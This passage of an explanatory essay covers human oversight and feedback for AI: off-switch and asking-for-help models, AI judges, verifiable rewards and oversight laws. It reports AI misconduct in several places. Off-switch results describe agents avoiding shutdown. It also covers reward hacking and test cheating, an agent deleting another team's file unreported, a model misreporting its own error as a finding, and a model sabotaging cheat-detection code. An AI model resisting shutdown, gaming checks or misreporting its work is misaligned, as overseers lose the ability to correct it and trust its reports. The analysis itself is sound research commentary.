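Between these extremes, the value of asking depends on the kinds of mistake people make. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about the action and different error rates for good and bad actions. In their model, asking beats acting if the harm that people prevent exceeds the benefit they block:

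P(bad) × average harm × share of bad actions refused > P(good) × average benefit × share of good actions refused.

The invoice agent can use this to decide whether to consult a tired reviewer. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of good payments, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve requests overall, and refuse bad payments as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

| Reviewer | Bad payments refused | Value of asking | Value of paying at once |
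|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 9.00 | 4 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 4.58 | 4 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 4.41 | 4 |
| Testers late in a session | 5% | 3.98 | 4 |

Asking a reviewer is worthwhile only if they refuse more than 5.4% of bad payments, and the tired testers refuse slightly fewer than that. When the reviewer is unreliable and the stakes are high, doing nothing can be better than either acting or asking. For example, if a fraud cost 500 instead of 50, paying immediately would be worth −41 and asking a tired reviewer −38.8, so the agent should leave the bill unpaid.

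Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for an agent whose belief about U is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[h′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty, σ², and with how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action. The second is the loss that corrections would cause if they came at random. As the agent learns what people want, σ² shrinks, and so does its reason to defer. This is reasonable if the agent has learned correctly. But an agent that has become confident of the wrong goal has the least reason to let people stop it, even though it is the one they most need to stop.

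Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

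Their game consists of a single decision, and the person is the only source of information about U. If the agent could learn about U in another way, it might do better to disable its off switch, find out and then decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that an agent helping a perfectly rational person should also sometimes avoid being switched off if it knows something the person doesn't. For example, the invoice agent may have confirmed a supplier's new bank details by telephone, while its reviewer sees only that the details have changed. Garber and colleagues find that letting the two communicate through a limited channel can even make the agent defer less.

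*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a situation in which people can override an agent only if it asks them, so safety depends on the agent asking. The off-switch results give little reason to rely on a capable agent to do so when it has private information and its reviewers are fallible. It seems safer to put the switch where the agent can't reach it, as with the approval gates that run outside the agent's program.

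### Asking before an irreversible mistake

In the recommendation example, a person who sees that the total has fallen back to 16 can swap the proxy and bring the total back to 20. Real damage may be permanent, and then even quick updates come too late. DAgger loses its advantage over plain imitation for the same reason when the system can't recover from a mistake.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a situation at each of T steps and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over the T steps is the probability of avoiding it at all T steps. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe at all T steps minus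 its own.

For an answer to be useful later, it has to carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization* and define it as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe. Using m(x′) instead of m(x) in situation x therefore changes the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

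Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent must keep asking for advice at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their proof constructs a world whose situations are numbered from 0 to 1 and divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

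Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks for help 1,000 times. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. But after about 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. In the full proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe shrinks to zero.

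The result is different if the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that a limited number of answers reveals most of it. For example, suppose a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. If they brake at 30 metres, they would also brake at 20, and if they don't brake at 30, they wouldn't at 40. Learning theorists measure learnability with the *VC dimension* of a class of policies, which is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class of braking rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 40 metres but not at 20. In the world of separate sections, any combination of answers is possible, so the dimension grows with the number of sections.

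For mentors from a class with a finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that does two things at each step:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random according to the weights. From time to time it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. It checks whether the mentor has recommended the chosen action in a similar situation before. If not, it asks.

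The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how risky each mistake can be. As the horizon grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero. The proof also requires that the situations not cluster too tightly in one place, unless the policy class meets a stricter standard of learnability.

A surgical robot could avoid every catastrophe by never operating, but it wouldn't be very useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment they can change permanently. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is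 which without trying one.

Under some earlier guarantees, an agent that chose Hell would count as successful, because it does as well as possible from then on. The 2025 paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path, so an agent in Hell falls behind at every step. The proof splits this shortfall into two parts, one from choosing worse actions and one from ending up in worse situations. It treats an action that could change where the agent ends up like one that could cause a catastrophe. If the total extra risk is R and the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, the shortfall is at most (T + 1) × R. R shrinks to zero as T grows, so the average shortfall per step does too.

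This shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient even when mistakes are permanent. It may take a very long time, though. The guaranteed share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If n is 1, the share halves whenever T grows 16-fold. If n is 10, T must grow about four-million-fold to halve it, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. A set of recorded examples to start from could reduce the number of questions considerably, according to Plaut and colleagues. They also acknowledge that the agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do, and must know in advance which class the mentor's policy belongs to.

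### Mentors who make mistakes

Both mentor papers allow for an imperfect mentor, but then they guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor's performance. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each step avoids catastrophe for 10,000 steps only 37% of the time, and an agent that learned perfectly from that mentor would do no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

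The mentor's policy must also stay the same throughout. If a mentor refuses a command in the morning and approves the same one in the afternoon, the agent has no single policy to learn. Approval fatigue, which *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns of, is likely to be worst at the start, because almost everything is unfamiliar to a new agent. The mentor's answers may therefore be least reliable when the agent most depends on them.

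Here too, random errors do less harm than consistent ones. In simulations reported in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), learners observed an expert who sometimes chose well and otherwise picked a wrong action at random. The expert's data helped less as errors became more common, and in the worst case did not help at all. An adversarial expert, whose choices consistently suggested a false picture of the world, could leave learners worse off than starting with no expert data.

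Small errors can also hide a preference completely. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves this with a choice between two actions. Suppose people with perfect judgement would prefer the better action 55% of the time, but reviewers' errors lower this to 50%. Their answers then give no information about which action is better, however many are collected. Someone has to find and correct the bias, perhaps by comparing reviewers' answers with known outcomes, before more feedback can help.

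### What creates the need for people

Removing the assumptions of these results one at a time shows what makes continued feedback necessary. Four conditions matter:

- The goal leaves out something that people value.
- Circumstances or people's wishes change after the system has learned them.
- A mistake can do irreversible harm.
- The system optimises quickly compared with how often people check it.

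The most basic of these conditions is an incomplete goal. If the proxy in the recommendation example included all four attributes, the service would reach a total of 20 and stay there without supervision. Chess programs need no human judgement of their moves because the rules define winning completely. For most work outside games, though, nobody can write a complete goal.

Optimising an incomplete goal causes harm, so the faster a system optimises, the more often people must give feedback. A service that stops optimising at (5, 5, 5, 5) stays at 20 even though its proxy ignores diversity and well-being. For the same reason, stopping a policy's training is usually safer than continuing to train it against a frozen reward model, as the Atari experiments suggest. Some risk remains because a policy with fixed parameters can still pursue a goal while it runs. Marklund and colleagues describe the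 safety of such frozen systems as an open problem.

Even a complete goal can become wrong when people's values change. Suppose the service has reached (5, 5, 5, 5) when its designers decide that diversity is worth twice as much as before. The total under the new values is 25, but it could be 26.5 if the service moved resources towards diversity. Periodic updating works well here because each new proxy can reflect what people want at the time.

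The agents that learn from mentors adapt poorly when the mentor's wishes change. If the situations still look the same, the check for unfamiliar situations never prompts the agent to ask. Only its random questions can reveal the change, and it asks fewer of them over longer horizons. The new answers must also outweigh the old ones. In one version of the 2025 algorithm, every disagreement with the mentor divides a policy's weight by the same factor. If the mentor's new policy has already lost weight over 1,000 old answers, the agent needs about 1,000 new answers that contradict the old policy before it gives the two policies equal weight. An agent whose mentor might change their mind should therefore keep asking at some minimum rate and gradually discount old answers.

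Sometimes circumstances change in response to the system, as when fraudsters alter their invoices after seeing which ones an agent pays. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person who knows what they want and an assistant that has to infer it from what the person does. If the environment adapts to both of them, and the person has M available actions but more than M possible wishes, then in some games every learning method falls short of the best strategy in hindsight by at least (M − 1)/(2M + 2) per step. With two actions, this is a sixth of a point per step, however long they play. The person takes part at every step, so continued feedback alone does not solve the problem.

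People can update the system's goal after a mistake they can undo, but they have to give feedback on an irreversible action before the system takes it, at least in unfamiliar situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also considers reversibility in deciding where people should step in, and would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

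The mentor results support relaxing human approval only in situations like those the agent has already handled reliably. An invoice agent that has paid 10,000 domestic bills correctly can pay the next one unsupervised. Its first request to send money to a new supplier abroad should still go to a person, preferably one who hasn't just approved 50 other requests.

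## What can replace feedback from people

Most of the scores that developers use to train language models no longer come from people's comparisons. According to Baldo and colleagues, the standard reward now comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. For tasks that a program can't check, such as counselling, developers often have another AI model judge the answers against written criteria. Both methods can score every answer the model being trained produces, which people can't do, but both make errors that training can exploit.

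### From written principles to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed the best-known form of AI feedback at Anthropic. They wanted a chatbot that handled harmful requests well, without having people compare its answers to them. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles, which they admitted choosing in a fairly ad hoc way, and used it in four steps:

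1. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers produces a starting policy.
2. This policy writes two answers to each request. A judge model reads both along with one of the principles, and gives a probability that each is the better one.
3. A reward model learns to predict these probabilities, just as it would learn from a person's choices.
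4. The policy trains against the reward model.

An AI judge that gives a probability provides more information than a person who only picks the better answer. If the judge gives one answer an 80% chance of being better, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when that answer's reward is higher by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. Judges that reasoned step by step before choosing were nearly always close to certain, which would have pushed the rewards far apart. Bai and colleagues got better results by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the difference to about 0.4.

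The AI judge labelled 182,831 pairs of answers. At a minute per pair, that would take a person about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. But people still supplied 135,296 comparisons of how helpful the answers were, so the AI replaced only part of the human feedback.

Too much training also produced a familiar fault, in which the policy put stock phrases into most of its answers to harmful requests, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues had collected the labels before this training began. An AI judge could have kept labelling new answers, which would correct the reward model where it had predicted the judge's labels wrongly. The new labels would not correct biases in the judge itself, so a judge that favoured comforting phrases would keep rewarding them.

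Anthropic still uses written principles. The constitution it published in January 2026 is far longer than the 2022 list, and much of it explains the reasons for its principles. Anthropic says its model Claude uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers.

Other developers use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics. One rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user, presumably because the policy would otherwise learn to flatter the judge. Moonshot also keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its standards adjust as the policy changes. The company acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous.

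Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Expertise may not solve this, because in research they cite, psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another even when rating a model's replies with a shared rubric. A rubric is another incomplete proxy, but people can read it and argue about what is missing.

### How AI judges compare with human ones

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some policies on human feedback and others on AI feedback, then asked people to rate the results. The starting policy in each task had learned only from examples.

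| What people said about the answers | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared summaries from the two trained policies, they preferred each policy's summaries half the time. AI feedback was therefore about as good as human feedback for summaries and helpfulness, and better for harmlessness. The AI models that gave feedback in this experiment were much weaker than today's, so the result probably understates what AI feedback can do on tasks like these.

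However, the raters gave quick opinions on short texts, and the AI judge had to reproduce such opinions. If people tend to prefer flattery, a judge that imitates them well will prefer it too. The comparison shows that AI can replace the typical rater, but not that it can recognise good advice.

For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had doctors write criteria for good answers to health questions, such as whether the answer tells someone with an emergency to seek help. Doctors then judged whether answers met certain criteria, and so did GPT-4.1. In five of seven areas, the model agreed with the doctors' judgements more closely than the average doctor did. Its job was fairly narrow, since doctors had already written the criteria and it only had to judge whether an answer met them.

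Mixing human and AI labels may work better than using either alone. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which comparisons would benefit most from a human label, and had a model label the rest. Reward models trained on the mixture scored 7 to 13% higher on a standard test than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most with requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

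### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

AI judges are harder to trust when the task is open-ended or the work they judge resembles their own. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and designing charts. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

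A judge that made the same mistake would have rewarded the report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in a later round, and none met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These results don't prove that the models would be bad judges, because judging work can be easier than doing it. But if a model mistakes a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery, it is risky to rely on it to judge someone else's experiment.

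Models may also favour writing by other models, or by themselves. The newsletter *AI Research Briefs* summarises a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 chose product descriptions written by language models over human ones in 87 to 88% of cases, and model-written abstracts of scientific papers in 77%. These figures alone don't prove bias, since the model-written texts may have been better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites research that accounted for quality and still found that models preferred their own answers and those of closely related models.

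A model used as a judge may approve its own wrong answers even if it has no preference for its own writing. A reader of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that a judge in effect answers the question itself and compares its answer with the one it is grading. Suppose a policy gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If the judge is the same model and repeats 70% of those mistakes, it approves 14 of the wrong answers, while a different model that repeats only 10% of them approves two.

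In the usual training process, all the candidate answers come from the same policy, so a judge that adds a point to anything the policy wrote adds it to both answers in a pair, and the result of the comparison doesn't change. The bias does harm if the judge favours the policy's most typical answers, or if the candidates include human work. Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy do harm whether or not the bias does, because the judge can't mark down an error it would have made itself. Using a judge from another developer should help, although models trained on much the same text may well share some errors.

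### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check some results without asking for anyone's opinion, such as who won a game, whether a sum is correct, or whether code passes its tests. Training can go on for longer when the reward comes from such a check than when it comes from a frozen reward model, because the check works just as well on answers that don't resemble earlier ones.

The arithmetic of training helps too. In a common method, the policy makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

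Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G.

If 4 of 16 attempts pass and a pass is worth 1, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each failure has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less probable. Once all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the task no longer changes the policy. Training against a frozen reward model has no such stopping point, because one answer nearly always scores a little higher than the others, even when the difference is an error.

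In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, using only the rules and the result of each game. It played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Winning was the whole goal, so the system did not settle into pointless behaviour even without human feedback.

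DeepSeek applied the same idea to a language model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a set format. It avoided learned reward models because the model might exploit them during large-scale training. R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages because the rewards covered only the answer and the format. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

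Mathematical proof has the strongest checks. In the language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof, so a system can't be rewarded for a wrong proof that sounds convincing. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained to prove or disprove about 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. Bad translations did little harm, because the computer could still check a proof or disproof of the resulting statement.

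These checks are now used far beyond competition problems. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. A computer can check the correctness of proofs this long better than any human reader can.

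People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero. A carelessly written statement that includes a division could be true for that reason alone, and a policy would receive the full reward for proving it.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Most checks outside mathematics cover much less of the goal. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei trained a policy on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The policy found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race but scored 20% more than human players on average. The game counted the points correctly throughout, and the policy would have kept circling in a longer run.

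Software tests leave similar gaps, because a program can pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that in a study of 22 models by the security company Dreadnode, agents passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

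Training makes such cheating more common if the check can't detect it. Suppose honest attempts pass a quarter of the time, a cheat always passes, and one attempt in 16 is a cheat. The average reward is then about 0.30. A cheat gets 0.70 more than that, while honest attempts get 0.05 less on average, so training shifts the policy towards cheating until almost every attempt is a cheat.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. Once the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on preferences about ordinary conversations made it behave well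 in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some of its work as an agent. Feedback, whether it comes from people or another source, therefore has to cover the kinds of work in which the model misbehaves.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

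| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range suggests that cheating on this scale is avoidable. Leading models are all trained heavily on checkable rewards, so the differences probably come from how well each developer closes loopholes and what other feedback it adds. The tracker doesn't separate these causes or show how much of the successful training involved people. It also covers only the kinds of cheating its designers anticipated.

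Catching a cheat may not be enough to discourage it, either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Of those who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. These results are about agents copying from a shared record, not about training. But developers who reuse agents' past work as training examples should remove the rejected cheats, not just label them.

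### What is left to people

People who no longer judge each output still decide what the automated judges look for. If they write a principle, they need to say what to do when two good aims conflict, such as being frank and being kind. If they write a test, they need to think of ways a system could pass it while defeating its purpose. This work takes far fewer hours than labelling answers, but each mistake matters more because the judge applies it to every answer.

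People also have to check automated judges. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using a model to look for cheating in records of agents' work. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. The US standards institute NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its own tool reported. Reviewing flagged cases exposes false alarms but not misses, so AISI also needed the test on cases found by hand. That test still includes only cheating that people were able to recognise.

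A small random sample can give a good estimate of a judge's average accuracy. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But Baldo and colleagues scored 512 answers at each of 200 steps in their training runs, or 102,400 in all. At an error rate just under 1%, about a thousand of those scores would be wrong, and training favours answers that the judge overrates. The auditor therefore needs fresh samples as the policy changes, and should check the highest-scoring answers especially closely.

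Human attention is also more useful on hard cases than on typical ones. Miranda and colleagues' results support sending people the comparisons where their labels add the most. A developer could also send people the answers on which AI judges from different companies disagree. This method misses errors the judges share, so some of the sample should still be random.

Neither substitute can completely take over the job of revising the goal. AI feedback makes revisions faster, because a developer can rewrite a principle and have the judge relabel old answers overnight, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons would need new comparisons. But someone has to know that the principle is out of date. If a firm decides that its email assistant should stop offering refunds by default, a judge with the old instructions will keep rewarding refund offers, and an audit that compares its verdicts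 with those instructions will find no errors.

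## What laws and military rules require

Laws on human oversight mostly concern the operating loop. They require a person to approve a decision, or to be able to watch a system and stop it. Requirements for the learning loop are fewer and vaguer, and hardly any say that people must provide the corrections.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers. It doesn't apply to purely military systems, and cars fall mostly under vehicle-safety law. An ordinary invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

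Article 14 obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who get this job must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
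- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In Baum and Laux's terms, this mainly requires a switch. Recruiters don't have to approve every ranking as long as they can override one. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider might conclude that some actions need approval, but the article doesn't prescribe approval.

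The duty on automation bias is weak because people can know about a bias and still have it. A warning in the user manual might satisfy the duty as worded, but it probably would not have made Anthropic's testers refuse many more of the dangerous commands. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

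Regulators will also struggle to tell whether a company complies. They can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but somebody has to test overseers at work to learn whether they press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes this choice between easy checklists and resource-intensive experiments as a key difficulty. Planted errors, like the fake dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, would be a reasonable compromise.

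The Act does require human approval before action in one case. If a system identifies people remotely by their bodies, for example by matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. But they may make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same blurry photograph. If the second checker repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will confirm 10% of false matches.

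Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can skip the second check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the wording of Article 14. Stand-alone systems, originally due to comply from August 2026, now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply.

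### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 contains the EU AI Act's most direct rule on continued learning. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on the market, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, although it need not involve feedback from people.

Suppose a hiring tool rates graduates of two universities highly, and the employer interviews nobody else. A year later, the tool retrains on data about which recruits did well. The data covers only graduates of those two universities, so it can't reveal that the tool was wrong about everyone else. Having a recruiter approve each shortlist doesn't fix this, because the recruiter sees only the people the tool picked. Interviewing and sometimes hiring a few randomly chosen rejected applicants would help, because their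 performance could expose the tool's mistakes.

A provider could meet this duty with software that draws the random sample, so Article 15 doesn't require continued judgement by people. The duty also covers only learning that happens after the system goes on the market. If a company trains a policy against a frozen reward model for months and then releases it with fixed parameters, the duty doesn't apply, although the Act's general standards of accuracy and robustness do.

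A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it, and normally has to do so again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, however, changes that result from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in the first assessment. This avoids a new assessment after every small update, but it relies on the provider to foresee what the system will learn, which OpenAI failed to do in the case of the goblins.

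Article 72 comes closest to requiring continued feedback. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies. Some of that data will come from deployers, who must also monitor the system. If deployers have reason to think it has become dangerous, they must tell the provider and suspend use. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. The provider does not have to correct a hiring tool that has become less useful but still meets the requirements.

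### The right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and already covers many of the decisions that the AI Act will regulate. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

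The article therefore requires, by default, that a person be involved before a decision takes effect, but its exceptions often require human review only on request. If a program refuses someone's loan application, that person may be entitled to a human review but has to ask for it.

A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this in their guidelines on automated decisions, which count human involvement only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score and a bank had then refused a loan, so each could say that the automated decision was not its own. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated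 decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This seems the right test, because it depends on how much the person at the last step influences the result.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception to automate a decision even if a person could have made it, so more people would have to ask for human intervention after the decision is made.

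A successful challenge corrects one decision. The bank does not have to use the correction to retrain the model, and the next applicant with the same profile may get the same refusal.

### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that the people in charge of weapons with autonomous functions can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that applies to every situation.

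Judgement in this sense can come long before the attack. A commander might send a drone to circle over an area for two hours and attack any enemy radar that switches on. The commander has considered the target type, the civilians nearby and how long the mission will last, but nobody decides to attack a particular radar. On the causal definition, the commander is in the loop for the launch, but everyone is out of the loop for the attack unless an operator can call it off.

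The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone that looks for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model isn't a specific group.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must verify, for instance, that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or ask an operator for more input if it can't. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

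Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles from very fast or numerous attacks by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. Supervision here means that an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This restates the time condition for on-the-loop oversight, which is hardest to meet for these weapons. The exemption is defensible, since waiting for approval could get people on the base killed. But a target that looks like a missile may be an aircraft with a crew, as the Patriot shootings showed.

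The directive is more specific than the AI Act about correcting a system's behaviour. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The military must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and retest it after any modification. If an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially, it needs a new senior review. The directive doesn't expressly forbid a weapon from learning in the field, but such learning would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

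Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for not clarifying ambiguities left over from 2012. A flexible standard is useful because a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city need different supervision. But the flexibility also makes it very hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. The department can also rewrite its own directive.

Congress may remove that last weakness. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes that wording, the department will no longer be able to drop the standard on its own, though the phrase will be as open to interpretation as it is now.

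In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under this principle, no weapon is launched unless people act. The policy statement carries no penalty. It also does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and a president with a few minutes to respond would have little chance to question a false warning.

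### Rules under negotiation in Geneva

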